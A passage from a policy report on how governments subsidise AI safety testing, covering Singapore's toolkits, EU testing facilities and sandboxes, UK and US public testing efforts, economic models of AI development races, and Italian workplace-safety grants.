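Singapore has aimed more directly at ordinary businesses. Its government began piloting the AI Verify toolkit in 2022 and released it as open-source software in 2023, under a foundation whose leading members included Google, IBM and Microsoft. Companies run the toolkit on their own computers, so they don't have to show anyone their models or their customers' data.

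AI Verify was designed for systems that classify or predict, such as one that approves or rejects loans. It checks whether the system treats groups differently, whether small changes in the input disrupt its output, and which information drives its decisions. It also includes a questionnaire on how the company manages the system. Since these tests do not suit chatbots, Singapore released a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, in 2024. Moonshot runs standard tests on language models and helps people search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

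In 2025 Singapore tried supplying people as well as software. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that were using AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One of the main lessons was that organisations should not expect to have suitable test data at the start. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records needs to know whether the summaries omit an allergy. General tests of medical knowledge don't measure this, so someone has to collect realistic records and decide which omissions matter.

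Shared software removes some of such a hospital's fixed cost, but most of it comes from working out what to test, which depends on the product. A public body could reduce that work by supplying example tests for common uses, such as summarising medical records, for each hospital to adapt.

Some new tools serve governments more than firms. In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, its first benchmark from a partnership with the American centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Developers could also benefit if they can run it, since small firms rarely employ the specialists that chemistry tests require.

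### The EU's testing facilities

The European Union's testing and experimentation facilities are the closest thing to the public laboratory in the example. There are four, covering health care, farming, manufacturing, and cities. They began work in January 2023 with a combined five-year budget of over €220 million, about half from the EU and the rest from member states and other partners. That averages roughly €11 million a year per facility.

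Each is a network of existing sites. A firm could try a weeding robot on a test farm, or test software for reading scans with a hospital's help. Small firms can get a discount, sometimes of the full price, within EU state aid limits. Access to these sites lowers a firm's fixed costs, because a ten-person company can't buy a farm or a hospital ward to test one product.

The facilities support product development as much as safety. A firm could use a week on a test farm to find out whether its robot sometimes fails to notice a person, or to make the robot weed faster. Public money for the second purpose may be worthwhile, but it adds nothing to safety. A funder that wanted safety work could make the discount conditional on testing for hazards.

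There is little evidence yet about results. The facilities were too new to judge when the European Court of Auditors reviewed the EU's support for AI in 2024. Counts of customers or completed tests would not be enough to judge them. A better evaluation would compare firms that got a place with similar firms that applied but did not, as the Italian studies of investment grants did, and would record which hazards each firm found and fixed.

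### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required every EU member state to have at least one sandbox by August 2026. The firm and the regulator first agree on a plan. The regulator then advises the firm on what the law requires, and at the end writes a report that the firm can use as evidence of compliance.

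Small firms take part in the sandbox free of charge, apart from exceptional costs, and some have priority. A firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does there, but it must still compensate anyone it injures. This combination seems sensible, since firms can find out what the rules mean at lower cost and still have the same financial reason to avoid hurting people.

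A sandbox mostly reduces a firm's legal fees and uncertainty. If a small company would otherwise spend €50,000 on lawyers to learn whether its product counts as high-risk, free advice could determine whether it launches the product. The company still has to do most of the testing, though. Some sandboxes may offer equipment or data, and the Act encourages them to work with the testing facilities, but regulators don't have to run laboratories.

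Spain started early and selected 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. Close supervision takes a lot of officials' time, so a sandbox is unlikely to reach more than a small fraction of firms directly. Officials can help other firms by publishing what they learn. For example, Spanish officials could help one company work out how to document a recruitment tool, then write a guide for others.

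The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the one that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and were 50% more likely to raise any. Extra capital could help a small AI firm pay for its safety work. But the increase may just mean that investors treat a place in the sandbox as a mark of quality. The study did not measure whether customers lost less money to faulty products.

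Britain may soon try the idea with AI agents that defend computer networks. HM Treasury's October 2026 package included £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", of which £25 million would go to a challenge fund for British innovators. It also promised "scoping" for a sandbox in which firms could deploy such agents in critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry, but the government must decide what form the sandbox will take before firms can use it.

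### Nvidia's offer of computing power

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia announced a donation "valued at $250 million" for British research on making AI agents safe and secure. The company will provide $50 million of computing power a year for five years. Most will go to the wider research community, and some to Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, led by Oxford and University College London.

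Nvidia has committed $250M of compute, and no cash, to UK AI safety research. Nobody had signed a contract when the company announced this, and the choice of suppliers, the technical design and the commercial terms were all still to be agreed (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). British cloud companies that partner with Nvidia will supply Nvidia processors, so the donation is partly a way to get researchers used to the donor's products. It can still be useful, but this is a reason to check what alternatives were available.

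The value of the gift depends on the price Nvidia uses to calculate it. If the list price were $4 per processor hour, $50 million would pay for 12.5 million hours, or about 1,400 processors running all year. A large customer that negotiated a price of $2 would pay $25 million for the same hours. Researchers would do better to ask for a fixed number of processor hours than for a dollar value.

The funding would not lower a firm's own safety costs, because it goes to universities and other researchers. The announcement includes no processor time for the two-hundred-person company to run its tests. Firms could benefit later from spillovers, but too late for a firm that has to test a model before the spring.

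Computing power also requires researchers who can use it. DSIT has set aside £2 million at each of two new AI laboratories to hire at least ten doctoral students, or at most £200,000 per student. This funding is small compared with $50 million a year of processor time. If British universities have too few researchers who can design large safety experiments, some of the processors will sit idle or run work only loosely related to safety.

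Subsidised computing for firms would raise a harder problem, because a processor that can test a model for dangerous behaviour can also train a better one. A firm that gets free processors for testing can move its own to training, a response the next section discusses. A facility could limit this shift by running the tests itself instead of giving firms processor time.

### Britain's biosecurity laboratory

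Ten days after Nvidia's announcement, the British government introduced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in funding, only a third of it public.

| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models and technical support |

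The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) also names Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI for biology, as partners. It gives no value or dates for their contributions and does not describe any contract. Some of its wording is tentative. For example, Google DeepMind "will look to provide" access to its models. HM Treasury counts another £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing treatments, which brings the public programme to £165 million.

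Model credits let the laboratory use a company's AI without paying. They probably cost the company less than their face value. If Anthropic spends 40 pence on electricity and processor time to provide what it sells for £1, credits worth £100 million cost it £40 million, and less if the laboratory doesn't use them all. The credits can't pay for a freezer or a biologist's salary, so the £100 million of public money has to cover almost everything besides use of the AI.

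The laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and on speeding up vaccines and treatments. The initial plans don't include testing whether a developer's model would help someone make a pathogen, although the laboratory's name suggests such work. The announcement offers firms no testing service, so the two-hundred-person company would still have to build its own laboratory or skip the bench study.

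The laboratory could still reduce harm without changing any firm's costs. If Britain could detect an outbreak a week earlier, an attack planned with an AI model's help might kill fewer people, whether or not any developer had done more safety work. The usual worry about subsidies is the opposite, that they lower a firm's costs without making anyone safer.

### Waiting for a test

A shared laboratory is cheap because several firms use it, and for the same reason a firm may have to wait. Suppose a laboratory tests one model at a time, each test takes two weeks, and the staff work 50 weeks a year. It can test at most 25 models a year. If requests arrive at random, a standard formula gives the average wait before a test begins:

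wait = length of test × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of the time that the laboratory is busy.

| Models a year | Share of time busy | Average wait before the test begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.7 weeks |
| 15 | 60% | 1.5 weeks |
| 20 | 80% | 4 weeks |
| 23 | 92% | 11.5 weeks |

When the laboratory tests 20 models a year, a fifth of its time is free, yet the average firm waits four weeks for a two-week test. A second team of the same size would cut the wait to about a day but leave each team idle 60% of the time. A facility meant to test models before release needs this spare capacity, as a fire station does, though a finance ministry might mistake it for waste.

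Real waits could be shorter if firms booked months ahead, or longer if they released models in response to each other. A month's delay could postpone $167 million of revenue for a large developer, so it would probably release the model without waiting for a voluntary test and let the evaluators look at it afterwards. A shortage of testers might therefore show up as missing tests rather than a visible queue.

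Someone also has to decide which firms get to use a testing facility first. A government worried about catastrophe would start with the most capable models, which belong to the richest companies, while one trying to lower fixed costs would favour small firms, as the EU does with its sandboxes. Auctioning places would be efficient in one sense, but it would put small firms last. Separate facilities for the two groups are probably better than one for both.

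### Secrets on both sides

Outsiders who test an unreleased model could learn about the developer's plans, and anyone who stole the version without safeguards would have a more dangerous tool than customers get. Testing over a connection to the developer's servers reduces the risk of theft, but it lets the developer see the testers' questions and perhaps train the next model on them. Moving the model to a government site hides the questions from the developer but exposes the weights to theft.

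Governments also keep some tests secret, sometimes for good reasons. A published test of whether a model can help someone make nerve agents would be partly a guide to making them. But a developer that learns only that its model failed a classified test may not know what to fix. The agreements with the American centre may help, since they were written to allow information-sharing and classified testing, though a firm still needs staff with security clearances to receive the details.

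Secrecy about general results is harder to defend. When the American centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, competitors and customers lost information that taxpayers had already paid for. AP reports that members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August 2026. Small developers also can't prepare for tests they aren't allowed to read about, and the White House had not released its voluntary framework for testing frontier models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

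### Tests that age, and tests that everybody shares

A public test can become too easy, and it can also end up in a model's training data, so that the model does well because it has seen the questions. Evaluators can keep some questions private, but they must eventually replace those too. A $2 million set of tests costs $500,000 a year if it stays useful for four years, but $3 million a year if it stays useful for only eight months. If a grant pays for building the tests but not for replacing them, firms will be left with free tests that no longer work.

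A shared testing facility can let more dangerous models go undetected if developers stop running their own tests, because a second test catches some of the models that the first one misses. Suppose each of two tests misses one dangerous model in five, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer that runs both will miss only one in 25. If it drops its own test because a free public one is available, it will miss one in five. Real tests often fail for the same reasons, so the benefit of running two is usually smaller than in this example.

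This suggests sharing the parts of testing that do not affect the results, such as the software that connects to a model or the rooms where participants work, while keeping more than one set of questions. Inspect suits this arrangement because firms can run their own tests with the same program.

### Who the testers depend on

A government evaluator needs the goodwill of the companies it tests if the law does not give it access to their unreleased models. A developer that dislikes a report could send its next model late, or not at all. Testers who fear this might soften their conclusions even if no one asks them to.

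AI companies and the governments that test their models are also connected through money and jobs. The 2025 press release that renamed the UK institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the new biosecurity laboratory on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give more money and support to the centre that tests its models, which may well have been good advice. None of these facts shows that a company has influenced a test, but they would make a favourable result harder for a sceptic to believe.

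The biosecurity laboratory will depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for models and credits. This dependence matters less while the laboratory works on vaccines and disease detection. If it later began judging how dangerous those companies' models were, it would have a conflict of interest, because the companies are two of its largest supporters. The government could prevent this by leaving such judgements to the AI Security Institute and paying for them entirely with public money.

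A public tester needs independence from politicians as well as from companies. AP reports that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. A fixed budget for several years and a duty to publish would protect a public tester from both politicians and companies.

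The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to provide accreditation, funding and independence for AI testing. According to the paper, safety claims rest "entirely" on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. This overlooks the work of the American and British governments, but it is true of much of the private market. Firms could pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales, and the body could assign the tester. Small firms would then pay less, and no firm could pick a tester for its leniency.

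American policy has left companies to choose and pay for their own safety checks. Six large technology companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies can easily afford the auditors, but the public will have trouble finding out how strict they are.

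### What a pass is worth

Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe in every situation. Singapore's government warns that AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is free from risks or bias, but a customer who sees only a certificate may miss that warning.

Suppose a public laboratory catches four out of five dangerous models, and developers never release the ones it catches. If sales stay the same, harm falls by 80%. But suppose customers treat a pass as proof of safety and buy more. If models that pass sell more than five times as much as they would have without the test, total harm rises, because the dangerous models that get through reach more people.

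A fivefold increase in sales is more plausible for a start-up that needs a certificate to sell to hospitals and government offices than for a company whose product customers already know. Laboratories could reduce the danger by publishing what they tested, which version of the model they used and what they did not examine. A hospital could then see, for example, that a model had passed a test for hacking but that nobody had checked whether it notices a patient's allergies.

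## How subsidies change the behaviour of competing AI firms

Cheap computing power lets an AI firm do more safety work, but the firm can also use it to build a more capable model that is harder to keep safe. Its competitors will then respond. In some economists' models of this kind of race, a well-meant subsidy makes a disaster more likely.

### A race with cheaper computing power

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager imagine several firms competing to develop a powerful AI system. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses x units for performance and z units for safety, its performance p and safety s are

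p = B × x^β

s = A × z^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work. α and β measure how fast the results grow with computing power. If either is 0.5, the firm needs four times the computing power to double that result. θ is the strength of the safety-performance trade-off. Doubling a system's performance halves its safety if θ is 1 and doesn't affect it if θ is zero. θ could be negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which few people will buy unless it is safe.

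Safety here means the odds against a firm causing a disaster, so a safety of 19 is a 95% chance of no disaster. A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of the firms' total performance. In the main version of the model, a disaster at any firm cancels the prize and imposes a loss on every firm. Each firm therefore has some reason to be careful, but it ignores its rivals' losses.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

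s = A × B^(−θ) × z^α × x^(−θβ)

If a firm multiplies both x and z by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More computing for both uses therefore lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1, and doubling both inputs multiplies safety by 0.84 when θ is 1.5 and by 1.19 when θ is 0.5.

A firm can change its mix when the price of computing falls, so Jensen and colleagues numerically computed each firm's best response to the others. For identical firms, they found the same threshold: cheaper computing lowers safety whenever θ exceeds α/β. They checked this for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove it in general.

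The change in mix softens the effect. Suppose two firms are identical, a disaster costs each of them as much as the prize is worth, and, at the original price of computing, each has a 95% chance of avoiding one. The chance that at least one firm causes a disaster is then 9.8%. Solving the model for these firms shows that halving the price of computing for both raises the risk to 10.5% if θ is 1.5 and lowers it to 8.8% if θ is 0.5. In the first case, the firms slightly more than double their computing for safety and slightly less than double their computing for performance, so the risk rises less than it would if the mix stayed the same.

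Nobody has measured θ for disasters. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. That result would favour cheaper computing, but a model that gives fewer harmful answers in conversation is not necessarily easier to control as it becomes more capable. Jensen and colleagues consider a strong trade-off "probably the more likely case".

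### Subsidising one firm

A government could instead lower the price for just one of the two firms, while the other keeps paying the full price. The table shows the result with θ still at 1.5.

| Price the favoured firm pays | Chance of a disaster | Cost of the subsidy, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 9.8% | Nothing |
| A half | 10.0% | 9% |
| A tenth | 9.6% | 65% |
| A hundredth | 7.5% | 420% |

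If a subsidy halves one firm's price, that firm does more safety and performance work, but its stronger system is slightly less safe. Its rival cuts safety work a little, because it is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a disaster. If the subsidy lowers the price to a hundredth, the favoured firm is so far ahead that its rival more than halves its computing for performance. The favoured firm can afford a lot of safety work, and both firms' systems become safer. Jensen and colleagues found that the risk of disaster approaches zero as one firm's price approaches zero, although it may rise first.

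The very large subsidy is mostly of theoretical interest. In this example it costs the public over four times what the winner gains, still leaves a 7.5% risk, and creates a near-monopoly. The result also depends on firms wanting performance only to win. If a more capable system is worth more even without a rival, the leader still has a reason to pursue performance, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result no longer strictly holds.

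The rival might take more risks instead of giving up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could develop a technology safely or take risks to go faster. Players who were behind were more inclined to take risks. A game is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake, but a funder that gives one firm a big lead is relying on its rivals to behave differently from these players.

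### Which firm should get the money

Jensen and colleagues also tried offering half-price computing to different firms when one was twice as productive at improving performance. When the trade-off was very strong, the safest policy was no subsidy. When it was fairly strong, the safest policy was to subsidise only the more productive firm, because a bigger lead eased the pressure on that firm and let it spend more on safety.

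When the trade-off was weak, helping the weaker firm was safer if any firm could cause a disaster, because a weak firm that fell further behind would cut corners. If only the winner could cause one, helping the stronger firm was generally safer. A funder worried about accidents during training might therefore support the weaker firm, while a funder worried about what the winner does with its finished system might support the stronger one.

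In the model, subsidising the more careful firm is the better choice only in some cases. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, and one firm thinks safety is difficult while its rival thinks it is easy. If they disagree strongly enough, the subsidy should go to the firm that thinks safety is difficult, because a firm that thinks safety is trivially easy will do very little safety work with the money. If they disagree only moderately, subsidising the more careful firm can make a disaster more likely than subsidising its rival would.

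A firm can also be careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, in which case it is often safer to subsidise its less careful rival. If the careful firm pulls ahead, the rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful firm may be unable to offset the added risk. If the rival pulls ahead, it has slightly less reason to cut corners, and the careful firm is less inclined to do so in response. In practice, though, this policy would reward firms for looking careless, and they would soon learn to do so.

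To choose correctly, a funder would need to know how strong the trade-off is, how productive each firm is, what each firm believes, and whether a losing firm can cause a disaster. Governments know very little about any of these. The model therefore gives them a better reason to avoid modest, general discounts on computing for frontier developers than to favour a particular firm.

### Subsidies that firms can spend only on safety

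A funder can avoid some of these problems by paying only for safety. Suppose the half-price offer in the two-firm example covered only computing used for safety. With θ at 1.5, the risk would fall from 9.8% to 8.3%, whereas half-price computing for everything raised it to 10.5%. The firms would still buy 14% more computing for performance, because extra safety work makes it less dangerous for them to increase performance.

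That calculation assumes that the government can tell safety computing from performance computing, and that the discount applies to every unit of safety computing. Firms can evade the restriction more easily when the government provides processors directly. For example, a firm might have 1,000 processors, with 300 used for safety and 700 for performance, and be unable to buy more at a reasonable price. A government then lends it another 200 for safety work only. The same equation, with θ = 1.5, gives the changes in safety below.

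| What the firm does | Processors on safety | Processors on performance | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its own processors where they are | 500 | 700 | Up 29% |
| Moves 120 of its own to performance | 380 | 820 | None |
| Moves 200 of its own to performance | 300 | 900 | Down 17% |

In every row, all 200 borrowed processors do safety work, so an inspector who checked only those would find nothing wrong. The firm can move at most 300 of its own processors away from safety work, because that is all it used for safety before the loan. It could completely offset a loan of up to 300 processors, but a loan of 500 would add at least 200 to its safety work.

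A firm that is lent processors for safety work may move its own processors from safety to performance work. A firm that could buy all the processors it wanted at the market price would behave a little better. It would buy fewer processors for safety, keep the savings, and do as much safety and performance work as before. Frontier developers are short of processors, so they have more reason to move their own to performance work.

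The government could require the firm to keep using its own 300 processors for safety work. The firm might then relabel performance work as safety work, as some firms relabelled other spending as research under China's tax scheme.

Safety research may not make AI systems safer even if it costs firms nothing. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems safe with little loss of performance, and that every company and government knows how to use. It questions whether such breakthroughs will always lead to safer systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which cites a 2022 working paper by Trager, Paolo Bova and others, concludes that technical safety research may not be enough unless people also consider how to deploy and govern it.

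### How much of the gain would faster racing cancel?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives an illustrative example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three laboratories race through a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At first, each laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable, 5% for safety and the rest for customers. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. This figure is a judgement about one scenario, and other forecasters give much lower figures.

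In the model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they speed up, raising capability research to 61% of their computing, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across Gan's examples of more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. A shared tool that improved every laboratory's safety research would probably have a similar effect, and two-thirds or more of the benefit would remain.

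Gan also tests a requirement that every laboratory use 25% of its computing for safety. The laboratories respond by putting the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk falls to 53.6%. If they also followed a common speed limit that maximised their joint value, the risk would fall to 4.1%. The model probably overstates how readily laboratories would give up their customers, because it leaves out revenue from current customers, which a real company would value.

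Each laboratory delays for another month only if that would reduce the risk enough, by about 8.3 percentage points of hazard a month at the chosen starting point. Of this, 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize to a rival, and the rest comes from impatience and from ignoring the danger to other laboratories. A subsidy for safety research doesn't change these motives, but it reduces the amount of risk that another month's delay would remove, so laboratories have less reason to wait.

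*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop their technology. Safety improves entirely through work done outside the firms, as it might if governments paid for all the research. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what society can handle safely. Even if safety improves almost as fast as firms can develop, racing at full speed can still be an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by slowing down alone. Public research would make such a race less dangerous without ending it.

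A flat subsidy could also lead competing AI firms to accept less risk, whereas one that grew with a firm's technology could have the opposite effect. This is an inference from the stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which analyses two firms that choose only when to stop developing. If each can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the percentage gain in profit from developing further equals the risk of a disaster that would end all profits. Suppose another year of development would add $100 million to a firm's $1 billion profit. That is a 10% gain, so the firm will not accept a risk above 10% a year. If the government also paid the firm a flat $1 billion a year for as long as there was no disaster, the same $100 million would be a gain of only 5%, and the firm would stop at a lower risk.

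### How many firms are racing

The effect of a subsidy may also depend on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

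Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical threshold. Below the threshold, firms expect to gain from AGI even allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, that a firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

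With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because developers have enough for both safety and capabilities work. With many firms, the same support makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain. Nobody knows whether today's handful of frontier developers is above or below the number at which the effect reverses, so a general subsidy for them could make AGI either safer or more dangerous.

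A subsidy can also change the number of firms. In Gan's model, each laboratory has its own computing power, and the number of laboratories affects total risk only by changing their behaviour. With two laboratories, they use 11% of their computing for capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. The figures rise to 50% and 75% with three laboratories, and to 95% and 81% with four. If help with fixed costs turned the two-hundred-person company into a fourth frontier competitor, it could increase the danger even though the company did more testing. Helping a downstream firm that was never going to train a frontier model would be much less worrying.

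According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government project that put safety before speed could, in some circumstances, encourage private competitors to slow down. The government would have to build AGI itself, which goes well beyond running a public testing laboratory. It would also have to remain cautious when a private firm or another country was about to win.

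### Suppliers and the firms that use their models

Tsoy's model of a supplier and its competing customers fits most firms that use AI better than a race model does, because most of them are not racing to build AGI. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, which can include collecting examples of questions the AI should refuse. It then bargains with each firm over the fee. After bargaining, each firm decides how much safety training to add.

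The firm cares about the total, T, which combines the supplier's contribution with the amount k that the firm adds. In the simplest version, its accident costs and safety spending come to

bA/T + λk

Here b measures how costly accidents are, A measures how strongly the firm's profits respond to its costs, and λ is the price of one unit of its own safety work. (This A is not the A in the race model.) The firm adds safety work until one more unit would save no more than it costs, which happens when the total, T, is the square root of bA/λ. If bA/λ is 100, the firm wants a total of 10.

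A subsidy covering 25% of a firm's own safety costs would lower λ by a quarter and raise the firm's target to about 11.5. The table compares the two cases.

| Supplier contributes | Firm adds without a subsidy | Total | Firm adds with a 25% subsidy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If the supplier's contribution rises from 6 units to 9, the firm cuts its own by the same amount, which is complete crowding out. If each unit costs $1 million, the firm saves $3 million, and its customers suffer as many accidents as before. The total rises only when the supplier contributes more than 10. By contrast, when the supplier contributes 6, the subsidy to the firm costs about $1.4 million and adds 1.5 units to the total.

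A government that wants more safety should subsidise whoever pays for the last unit of it. That is the firms if they add safety work of their own, or the supplier if it already does so much that the firms add nothing. Tsoy finds that a supplier can do this much when it has many customers, because a single improvement then benefits all of them and lets the supplier charge each of them more.

A subsidy to the firms may lead the supplier to do less safety work, because firms that can improve safety cheaply themselves will pay less for a supplier to do it. In Tsoy's model, the firms make up the whole difference, so total safety still reaches the new target. In practice, a small firm might lack the skill to do the work the supplier stopped doing.

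Subsidising the supplier can still save money. Suppose that, because its training is less suited to each firm's product, the supplier needs 25 units of work to provide every firm with 5 useful ones, and 100 units to provide 10. Ten firms that each did 10 units themselves would spend $100 million in total. If the supplier did 25 units and each firm added 5, the total cost would be $75 million and every product would be just as safe. A subsidy could correct the supplier's tendency to underinvest, and the industry would gain $25 million, but the number of accidents would not fall.

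Subsidies that require downstream firms to meet a minimum safety standard could lead upstream developers to do less safety work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. If regulators impose a weak minimum standard on the specialist alone, the developer does less safety work because it knows the specialist will have to meet the standard anyway. The final product can end up less safe than it would be without any regulation. A grant with a similar requirement might have the same kind of effect.

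Tsoy does not find the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues find, and attributes the difference to their model, which assumes that each extra unit of investment costs more than the last and leaves out direct competition and bargaining. Both papers support some pressure on the developer. In Laufer and colleagues' model, suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other will do its part.

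### When a government supplies the safety work

Tsoy's supplier is a company, but a government could also provide a downstream firm with safety training data or finished tests. If the firm can use public work in place of its own, the same arithmetic suggests it will cut its own work one for one until the public contribution reaches the firm's target. This is an inference that Tsoy does not test. It also assumes the firm already does some safety work. A firm doing none can't cut back, so any useful public contribution increases its total.

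A public laboratory could avoid crowding out a firm's own safety work by making that work cheaper instead of replacing it. Free access to trained supervisors, for example, would raise the firm's target, as the 25% subsidy does. By contrast, a finished report on whether a model gives dangerous advice would replace some of the firm's own testing. Many public facilities do some of both, so the effect could vary between services at the same facility.

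The firm's target reflects only the accidents that cost it money, and Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes. If people outside the firm bear most of the harm, a target of 10 units might be far too low. The government would then have a good reason to supply 15 or 20 units, even though the first 10 would mostly save the firm money.

### Adding the fixed cost

None of these models includes a fixed cost, such as a laboratory, that a firm must pay before it can do any safety work. In Jensen and colleagues' model, even a tiny amount of computing produces some safety, and firms cannot enter or leave the race. Tsoy's firms pay the same price for every unit, starting with the first. Gan fixes the share of computing that goes to safety. The models can therefore predict how subsidies change the amount of safety work, but not whether a subsidy would lead a firm to start doing it.

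Some simpler race games include a flat cost for safety. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in each round. A safe developer pays a fixed cost, c, however much it earns. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and works s times as fast, so it gets a larger share of the round's benefit, b.

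Suppose b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. If both developers are safe, each receives 2 and pays 1, which leaves 1. If one switches to unsafe work, it receives 2.4 and pays nothing. A government that covered the whole cost of safety would raise a safe developer's earnings to 2, still less than 2.4. To match 2.4, the government would have to pay 1.4 per round, because the developer also needs compensation for going more slowly. The danger of unsafe work could reduce the payment needed, but these per-round earnings do not include it.

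*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends this kind of game to more companies. If all N companies are safe, each earns b/N − c per round. With the same numbers, four companies break even and five lose money. The market in the earlier example could also support only so many laboratories, but here the cost recurs every round and a company cannot lower it by sharing a facility with rivals.

Adding a fixed cost to Tsoy's example can make crowding out worse than one for one. Suppose a unit of safety work still costs $1 million a year, but the firm must also spend $3 million a year on a testing team before it can add any. If outsiders contribute 5 units and the firm adds none, accidents cost it $20 million a year. If the firm adds 5 units for $5 million, accident costs fall to $10 million. The net saving of $5 million is more than the $3 million the team costs.

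Now a public body raises the outside contribution to 6. Without its own programme, the firm would lose $16.7 million a year to accidents. Adding 4 units would cut this to $10 million, but after paying for those units the firm would gain only $2.7 million, less than the testing team costs. The firm closes its programme, and total safety falls from 10 to 6. In Tsoy's model, the total never falls when the supplier does more. In this example, the extra public work leaves customers less safe until the outside contribution reaches 10. A grant of about $333,000 a year towards the testing team would keep the programme open.

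## Evidence from subsidies for workplace safety

Workplace safety is the closest direct test of whether a safety subsidy prevents harm, because governments have paid firms to make their workplaces safer and then counted the injuries. Accidents at work are also common enough to compare between firms that got money and firms that didn't. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) cites more than 3.2 million non-fatal accidents a year in the European Union that kept someone off work for at least four days.

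Few governments have paid firms to improve workplace safety, and Italy is the main exception. Dettmann, Ragazzi and Sella explain in *Risk management systems for occupational safety and health* that most countries rely on rules backed by inspections and fines, along with training and advice.

### Italy's ISI programme

INAIL, the public body that runs Italy's compulsory insurance against workplace accidents, has put about €3 billion into safety grants since 2010 through its ISI programme. *Assessing the effectiveness of incentives in occupational safety* (Ragazzi, Sella and Radin, 2023) describes yearly calls for applications, aimed at small firms. The grants cover up to 65% of an investment, to a maximum of €130,000, so a firm that buys a €200,000 machine could pay only €70,000 itself.

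INAIL pays nothing for measures that the law already requires, but some money can still go to investments that firms had planned anyway. An investment can qualify if it improves safety as well as production, so a firm can use the grant to buy a more productive machine that is also quieter. The 2013 call covered the replacement of equipment in use since before 1996, and some owners would probably have replaced machines that old within a few years. A grant that brings the replacement forward can still prevent injuries in the meantime.

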